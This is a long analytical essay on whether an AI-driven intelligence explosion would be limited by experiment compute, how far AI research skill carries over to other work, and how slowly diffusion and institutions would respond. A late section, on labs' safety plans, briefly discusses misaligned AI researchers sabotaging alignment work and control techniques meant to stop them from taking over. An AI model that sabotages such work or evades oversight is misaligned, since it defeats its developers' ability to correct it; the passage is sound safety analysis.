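The simulations also don't estimate when progress would accelerate. Each one tests whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if compute and human staff stayed fixed, and a run counts as an explosion whether the acceleration becomes noticeable in two years or in twenty. To get a probability for, say, the end of 2030, a forecaster would also need to estimate how far automation will have got by then, how long the acceleration takes to build up, and whether companies or governments will have held it back.

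The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could stop an explosion that the model allows. Two other omissions could each cause it to miss an explosion. In the model, AI never becomes able to do every research task, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

Forethought's 60% is a different kind of number because Davidson and Houlden offer it as their actual odds, but it applies only once a developer has automated all of its AI research, whenever that happens. Someone who thinks full automation by 2030 is unlikely can accept the 60% and still think an explosion by 2030 is unlikely.

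## Why plentiful AI researchers could make compute more contested

Millions of AI researchers could think of far more improvements than a company could test. A typical test trains one model with the proposed change and another without it, and both runs need chips. The best economic argument for the persistence view is that when one input suddenly becomes plentiful, the inputs used with it tend to become more valuable, so plentiful research labour should make people compete harder for compute.

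The strength of this argument depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments. It can to some extent. For example, a team could spend longer on the theory behind a new training method and test it on models of three sizes instead of twenty. If AI researchers could keep making that trade, a shortage of compute for experiments would barely slow them down. Otherwise, most of their ideas would have to wait for the compute needed to test them.

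### Measuring the trade-off

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure this trade-off too. Tadepalli applied it to research tasks, some for AI and some for people. Here the two inputs are research labour (L) and experiment compute (K), which his model leaves out. The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output Y is:

Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

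σ also describes how a company responds to prices. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more compute per researcher.

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Suppose research labour then grows 1,000-fold while experiment compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, output rises to only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At σ = 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

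| σ | Research output | Compute's share of the value | What an extra unit of compute adds, compared with before | What an extra unit of labour adds, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 99.9% | 4× | 1/250,000 |
| 1 | 32× | 50% | 32× | 1/32 |
| 2 | 266× | 3% | 16× | about half |

Compute's share of the value is the share it would earn if each unit of an input earned what the last unit adds. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, a thousand times as much research labour only doubles the company's progress. Another researcher would then add almost nothing, so its managers would argue about which experiments get the compute.

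At σ = 2, compute's share falls to 3%, but this need not end the argument over compute. An extra unit of compute adds 16 times as much as it did before, because there is much more labour to use it. Compute's share falls only because labour's total contribution grows even more.

### When the researchers run on the same chips

The 3% is also misleading because AI researchers themselves run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock of compute has to divide it between the researchers and their experiments.

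Suppose one unit of compute supplies e units of research labour. If the company spends R units of compute on running researchers and E units on experiments, it gets eR units of labour. At the best split, an extra unit of compute adds the same output in either use. With equal weights, an extra unit for experiments adds output in proportion to E^(−1/σ), and an extra unit for researchers adds output in proportion to e × (eR)^(−1/σ). These are equal when R ÷ E = e^(σ−1).

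At e = 1, researchers and experiments each get half the compute, whatever σ is. At e = 100, researchers get 9% of the compute if σ = 0.5 and 99% if σ = 2. The split becomes more lopsided as researchers need less compute for the same work. At e = 10,000, they get 1% if σ = 0.5 and 99.99% if σ = 2.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the equal weights are a guess and e depends on what counts as a unit of labour. The formula also implies that doubling the total stock of chips doubles research output for any σ, though progress would rise by less if researchers duplicated each other's work. Going from e = 1 to e = 100 raises the research output of each chip about 3-fold at σ = 0.5 and 50-fold at σ = 2. Better AI researchers therefore make chips more valuable in both cases, and the gain is larger when experiments are not a bottleneck.

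Some of this shift has begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. If compute moves towards AI researchers as they get cheaper, that would suggest that σ in the formula is above 1. OpenAI's figure is weak evidence for this, because the share probably started very small and the models were also becoming able to do more kinds of work.

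AI-driven efficiency gains haven't ended the compute shortage so far. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol cut running costs in several ways on its own, but the same post describes a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". If people run a task more than twice as often when its cost halves, efficiency increases the total demand for chips.

### What company spending shows

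Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They used 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the amount of compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

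This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute. But if useful experiments have to be near the size of the latest models, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of them as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

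The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Over the decade, companies' research spending shifted from wages towards compute. A unit of computation became much cheaper over the same years, so by the first measure companies seem to have been substituting compute for researchers as its price fell. But a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as its price rose, so they probably can't do without it.

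| Version of the estimate | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the pattern as qualitatively similar across these checks, which is true of the frontier version. But the raw-compute estimate falls from well above 1 to slightly below it when they calculate compute prices differently. The raw-compute version also implies that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, but doing so changed it completely.

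The data are too coarse to decide between the versions. Nobody outside the companies has yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but they warn that the frontier result could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the frontier equation, where they cancel out. The result then depends on how staff numbers moved with prices, which is poor evidence about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

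Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion needs only the familiar condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it needs ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### How fast research could go on fixed chips

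When σ is below 1, there is a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. With equal weights, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the current pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works out what this means for values of σ that economists have estimated in other industries:

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
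|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Epoch AI had cited an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. Studies of manufacturing typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also tend to cover short periods, and σ moves closer to 1 over longer ones as companies find production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. That adjustment takes people years or decades. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but he gives no evidence for that speed.

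His point about the quality of researchers is harder to dismiss. Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a developer were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if sixfold were the ceiling on gains from better researchers, AI researchers better than any person would add little. Davidson considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early.

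He also argues that a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic improvements have historically made training runs more efficient too. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be near the size of the latest models, because better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the research workforce was growing over those years and could have made up part of the loss.

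Developers can improve AI in several ways, including through better data and better tools around an existing model. A developer would put its AI researchers on whichever method needed the fewest experiments, so a compute bottleneck would stop progress only if it affected every method.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, so compute would not hold back an explosion until its later stages. This seems a little optimistic, because the two ends of that range already give very different results with a thousand times as much research labour, which the previous section described as plausible. The formula gives a speed-up of about 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency) within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%.

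#### Bob's laboratory

A thought experiment makes the low ceilings look implausible. Imagine a developer with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. With σ = 0.71 and equal weights, the formula implies that billions of brilliant colleagues could speed up Bob's work only sixfold. That is absurd, because today's developers are obviously more than six times as fast as Bob.

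The formula gives a sensible answer if the equal weights describe today's developers instead of Bob. Bob supplies 1/20,000 as much labour as a developer with 2,000 researchers, and under the formula he makes about 1/3,700 as much progress. Extra colleagues could then speed him up about 21,000-fold before he ran short of compute.

So the sixfold ceiling applies only to a company for which labour and compute currently matter about equally. Developers pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that more of either input would help even without more of the other. But it would be quite a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping soon after the level developers have already reached.

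The last decade is also hard to explain with a low σ. Compute has grown far more than research staff, and developers have spent a growing share of their budgets on it even as it got cheaper. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck and that share should have shrunk. Someone who favours a low σ can reply that the real input is frontier-sized experiments, and that their number hasn't grown. Measuring the input this way also reverses Whitfill and Wu's result, so the disagreement depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

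#### Whether small experiments are good enough

There is some evidence that gains from better algorithms depend on compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson describes research in which his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial training of language models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it, so capabilities would eventually stop improving on a fixed stock of chips, however good the algorithms became.

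The weight on compute matters as well as σ. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at a frontier developer. They show that if experiment compute stayed fixed, this weight would cut r to a third of its usual estimate at σ = 1, where there is no maximum speed. Their estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.6, well below the level at which progress accelerates.

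Forethought cut its estimate of r by only a quarter to account for fixed experiment compute. A two-thirds cut at that step, with the later adjustments unchanged, would lower the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5. The larger cut is too severe if better software reduces the compute that useful experiments need. Still, a reader who accepts Davidson's σ has good reason to doubt that software progress would keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they discover, which would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

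### How long the chip stock would stay fixed

All these calculations hold the number of chips constant, which is reasonable for a few months but not for years. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. At that rate it would grow by about a third during a three-month burst of software progress and 11-fold over two years.

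AI could also speed up chip growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves its own algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so that each factory can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and eventually also do the mining and transport. Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order, with each one continuing as the next begins.

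| Type of intelligence explosion | Loops it needs | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model (about three months) | about 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making enough new chips (many months) | about 75% |
| Full-stack | All three | Building factories (years) | about 90% |

The percentages are very rough. They apply after AI has taken over the work in question, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They rise down the table because each added loop relaxes a limit on the ones above it. Hardware research has historically had high returns, and robots that can build everything needed for more robots could roughly double output each time their number doubled. So even if a shortage of compute for experiments stopped a software explosion, a slower explosion might follow as the chip supply grew.

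In one such path, which Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a quick burst and then slows. Later explosions begin gradually because they have to wait for chips and factories. They could still become extremely fast, since AI might also shorten those delays. Nvidia can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

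During the first burst, a developer that wanted much more compute would have to take it from another use, because it could not get new chips quickly enough. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by turning every customer away. A sudden speed-up in research would therefore make existing compute more contested at first.

Money and politics also affect how long the shortage would last. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating at individual companies. But developers may run out of people willing to finance ever larger purchases, and local opposition got at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

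### What people would argue about

If σ is well below 1, the most familiar disputes would continue inside the company. Researchers would propose far more experiments than the company could run, and teams would compete for large test runs much as they do now. Compute for running extra AI researchers would be easy to get, because they would only add to the backlog of untested ideas. A manager who controlled access to large runs would have more influence than one who controlled thousands of AI researchers.

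If σ is above 1, experiments would take up little of the compute, and people would argue about how many AI researchers each project could run. Developers already have to divide compute between research and serving customers, but the choice would be harder if an extra rack of chips could do the work of an entire research department. Rivals would also have more reason to refuse to sell each other compute, since any they sold would add to a competitor's research workforce.

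Who took part in these disputes would depend on which feedback loop was driving progress. In a software explosion, whoever already owned the chips and the best algorithms would be in control, most likely one or more US companies. Once progress depended on new chip technology, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they run much of the supply chain. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power plants and construction on an enormous scale, which could favour countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

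Compute could stop being worth fighting over if extra research stopped producing gains, for example because software had reached its physical limits. Davidson and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that reaching those limits would take about a trillionfold increase in effective compute. Compute would more likely remain scarce for as long as an explosion lasted, which supports part of the persistence view.

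But scarcity doesn't guarantee a dispute. People argue over compute today because several people want it for different purposes and each has some power to get it. An owner could instead decide who gets its chips by auction. If one company owned all the chips it used and a single AI system divided them according to a single goal, nobody would bargain over compute, even if it were extremely scarce.

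## From faster AI research to change outside the company

A burst of AI progress would start inside a few companies, and for a while most of the world might not notice. Systems that were excellent at AI research would have to become good at other work, such as engineering, medicine or military planning, before the progress changed much outside those companies. The systems would then have to produce new technology, and people would have to use it widely, or fear it, before companies and governments changed how they operate. Each step can be slow for its own reasons, and one slow step could leave today's institutions in place for years after AI research had sped up.

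### Whether skill at AI research carries over

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems that excel at AI research would not quickly come to excel at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would have only test scores to aim at, so the scores could keep rising while the systems got no better at real work.

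Reed observes that AI models get good at what they can practise. Developers now improve them largely through practice environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. At Mechanize, which sells these environments, one engineer spends about a week building each one to fix a single weakness in a model. Programming suits this approach because the internet has an enormous amount of code, which is the finished work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training a model on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed thinks more efficient learning methods wouldn't help, because models would still have nothing relevant to learn from.

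Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Researchers can tell whether simulated practice has worked only by checking it against the real job. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems. And some information doesn't exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer. He therefore expects AI to get good at most jobs only by doing them, for customers who agree to share the results. He still thinks superhuman AI is possible and doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years.

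Forethought answers this kind of argument by distinguishing a trained model from a learning algorithm. A model trained on chess is no use at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can master both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. AI researchers in a data centre would therefore need to invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, rather than learn every job themselves. Gathering the examples could then be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

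Reed had anticipated part of this when he asked how the AI researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Forethought suggests developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. If a method that worked for code and mathematics also worked for World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems, it would probably work for physical and commercial tasks.

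That is a sensible test, but nobody yet has an algorithm that would pass it. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, and Forethought says it is unclear how much this has improved. The recordings show how people do a job, so they could bring an AI system up to those people's level, but to go far beyond it the system would probably need to practice the job itself. In drug development or diplomacy, where results take years, that practice would be slow. Reed's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will suddenly become superhuman at everything than against the idea that it will quickly become competent at most things.

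Companies might also refuse to share their data, since it often keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought gives the example of three imaginary sandwich companies, each making $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would hold the only remaining data and could take $4 of that. Each company would like to be the one that doesn't sell, so the deal that would make everyone better off might never happen.

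Forethought expects competition to end most such refusals, because a company that adopted AI would pressure its rivals to do the same. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. But that guess doesn't cover many of the institutions that would have to respond to the explosion, including electricity grids, courts and government departments, because they are not competitive industries.

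Data shortages could also slow the explosion itself. Current models understand today's research methods because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them. No such material will exist for new methods that AI systems invent, so they may be worse at using their own methods than ours. Forethought thinks this would lengthen every stage of progress by about the same factor. If two successive stages would otherwise take four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks. Progress would still speed up, and Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a lack of data could significantly delay automating AI research.

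### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that if AI systems became good at research in general, they would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine squeezing everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been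 forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

The danger comes from what wouldn't speed up, including human thought, conversation and the timetables of institutions. If everything sped up by the same amount, history would be the same but shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch with a second version, in which the century lasts its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

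Their argument that this could happen is based on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs about a tenth as much compute as the year before and the available compute grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, the total would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

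MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. This allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research doesn't feed back into faster software progress, but research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people. Growth could fall far short of that and still exceed 600-fold.

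The need for physical experiments is the main weakness in this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for it by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, but they assume that figure rather than estimate it. They also assume that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which is false if σ for thought and experiments is well below 1. They reply that AI researchers could design much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also expect abundant research labour to attract more investment in laboratories. These replies seem plausible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't quantify them.

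Progress is an average across fields, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. The mix of technologies matters at least as much as the total, because a century of new mathematics would strain governments much less than a century of new weapons.

AI could speed up harmful technologies more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in cyber security, because both can run at the speed of software.

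### From invention to everyday use

The best-known case for a slow final step is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, which turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads. Diffusion can require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

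In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms in general start using the tool. A better model does little to speed up a firm's partners, insurers and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay.

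Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about how little people use the AI they already have. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of US doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, notes that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He compares this to the electrification of factories, which took decades because owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganised the factories around them.

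Other researchers conclude from similar figures that AI is spreading unusually fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history.

These findings are compatible with slow diffusion, because they count everyone who uses AI at all. Data on companies better show how far organisations have changed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, and two-thirds used it mostly to help staff with their existing tasks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*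 (August 2026) shows the share of US firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. Adoption is growing steadily, but far more slowly than the models' capabilities.

All this evidence comes from AI that people have to fit into their own work. A system that could do a whole job might be more like a new employee who learns how the office works, and new companies could organize around such systems without waiting for old ones to change. Licensing rules and liability would still slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove such outside obstacles by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

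Slow diffusion also protects less against misuse than against unemployment. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their argument about jobs in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of their essay, but noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they want governments to invest in defences across society. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, adds that a technology's effects can arrive gradually and still be unprecedented.

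Governments can also act before AI spreads through the economy. The US issued an export control directive on two of Anthropic's models because of what they might do, long before most companies had reorganised around AI. Disputes over compute could therefore change very early in an intelligence explosion, while hospitals and law firms carried on much as before.

### Ten years between audits

If AI progress ran ten times faster than today, a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Ten times as much progress would then happen between any two fixed dates on an institution's calendar.

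| Interval | Length | Progress covered at 3× today's pace | Progress covered at 10× today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical AI safety incident in California | 15 days | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Quarterly compute budget | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Annual audit | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to start | about 1 year | about 3 years | about 10 years |
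| Postponement of the first EU high-risk duties | 16 months | 4 years | 13 years |

The RAISE Act sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. New York's governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A year is a normal amount of time for companies to prepare for a new law. But if AI progressed at ten times today's pace, the models the act covered on its first day would be as far ahead of the models its drafters knew as today's models are ahead of those from 2016.

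The European Union's AI Act is slower still. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that lawmakers have delayed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for a second group of systems. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

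The last column of the table overstates some of these delays. The EU's high-risk duties apply to AI in use, and hiring departments would not adopt new systems ten times faster just because developers invented them ten times faster. The conversion fits the RAISE Act better, because that law applies to developers.

It also assumes that progress is already running ten times faster when the interval begins. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, reaching that speed takes about a year and a half. The first year would bring only as much progress as about 17 months at today's pace, so a government that started drafting a law at the start would not have fallen far behind. The next six months would bring about three years' worth. An institution that needs a year to act could cope with the early part of such an explosion, but only if it started while the acceleration was still hard to distinguish from a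 year of unusually good progress.

### Whether slow institutions would fail

An institution that decides slowly can still work well if it doesn't have to repeat the decision. For example, a law could require outside tests before a developer uses any new model for its own research. The law would apply whether the developer produced one model a year or one a week. At the faster pace, the testers would need more staff or better tools, and without them the developer would have to wait. Rules could also slow progress deliberately. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period, which would make AI progress keep to the institution's timetable.

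Rules based on training compute go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a software explosion let developers train equally capable models with a thousandth of the compute, many powerful models would fall below that threshold and would not be covered unless officials added them individually. A rule based on what a model can do would last longer but be harder to apply.

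According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws, including California's, New York's and the EU's, either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify what developers must report about it. An intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company was using internally, perhaps months before it released them. The company could therefore obey the law without officials learning that its research had sped up.

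AI could also help officials work faster. It can already summarise evidence and draft text, and Chan and colleagues want governments to work out how to use it safely in policymaking before an emergency. It would help most where delays come from a shortage of staff, and less with hearings, elections and court cases, which take time partly so that people can object. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superhuman advisers to improve decisions a great deal, but think the speed of human brains and fixed schedules would still limit how quickly they are made.

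Physical constraints would give institutions some time to adapt. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics and cyber operations long before it did at most other work, in which case a cyber security agency could have only weeks to adapt while a drug regulator had years.

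Speed alone therefore doesn't show that institutions would fail. They would be most likely to fail where a harm could spread without needing factories or customers and the response required many people to agree on a new decision.

Chan and colleagues propose making those decisions beforehand and carrying them out when the evidence appears. They want governments to write emergency plans for sudden unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI systems. Officials could agree procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research workloads, and develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping to an agreement. Some of these preparations involve legal and physical safeguards that take years to put in place, so a government that began during an explosion would finish too late.

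Advance preparation also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every developer except a favoured one. Kapoor and Narayanan object to "extraordinary" interventions, meaning measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. Having a legislature approve the powers years in advance would answer the objection about lawmaking but not the other two. A legislature that doubts an intelligence explosion will ever happen also has little reason to spend time on such powers.

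Prepared measures also need a measurable trigger. Some developers voluntarily publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Chan and colleagues describe the coverage as incomplete and uneven. With better figures, institutions could tie their timetables to progress instead of the calendar. For instance, a company could review its compute budget each time its software became twice as efficient. By Chan and colleagues' figures, it would now hold a review every four and a half months, which is less often than OpenAI ran its budget process in 2023 and 2024. If progress were ten times faster, it would hold one every two weeks.

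## Whether companies would assign AI researchers to safety work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety plans in which AI systems do more and more of the work of making later systems safe. These plans depend on the companies assigning enough AI labour to that work. Most of their human researchers now work on making AI more capable, and the simplest forecast is that most of their AI researchers would too.

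This forecast combines parts of both views by assuming that the research workforce could grow a thousandfold within a few years but that the company's priorities would stay the same.

### The plan the companies share

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Under the plan, a developer would build a system about as good at alignment research as its human staff, then run many copies of it to align a somewhat more capable successor. That successor would help align the next system, again only slightly more capable than itself, so people would never have to work out alone how to align something far cleverer than they are.

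The plan could fail at the start if the first system was misaligned and deliberately did bad work. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers would need control techniques, which are ways to get useful work from a model that might be trying to undermine that work. Checking everything the AI researchers did would slow them down, but checking very little would give them a chance to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control would work on early systems.

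She would also assign AI researchers to protective work outside alignment, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, speeding up the response to new diseases, and helping governments reach compromises.

### Why safety might keep its small share

Frontier developers already employ thousands of human researchers. If managers thought most of these researchers should work on alignment, they could reassign them now. They haven't, so there is little reason to expect that they would assign human-level AI researchers differently.

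Competition would make a change harder. The first company to automate its research would probably have a rival only a few months behind, and its managers could say, as they do today, that slowing down would hand the lead to someone less careful. They could say the same after each later advance. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing, the company says that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

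A company could reply that its priorities suit today's models, which aren't very dangerous, and that it would change those priorities as the danger grew. That position is coherent, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company means it. OpenAI's 20% pledge is the best-known attempt to commit to such a priority in advance, yet managers refused the safety team's requests for compute.

The share of human staff who work on safety may still be a poor guide to the share of AI labour assigned to it. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so a company might employ few of them even if it wanted more. But it could run as many copies of a good AI alignment researcher as its chips allowed. It could no longer blame a small safety effort on a shortage of researchers, so its division of compute would show its priorities more directly.

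### Fifty researchers or fifty thousand

Even if the share of researchers working on safety stayed the same, safety research would get far more labour. A company with 1,000 researchers and 5% of them on safety has 50 people working on safety and 950 on everything else. If it later has a million AI researchers and keeps the same share, 50,000 work on safety and 950,000 on everything else, so the ratio is still 1 to 19.

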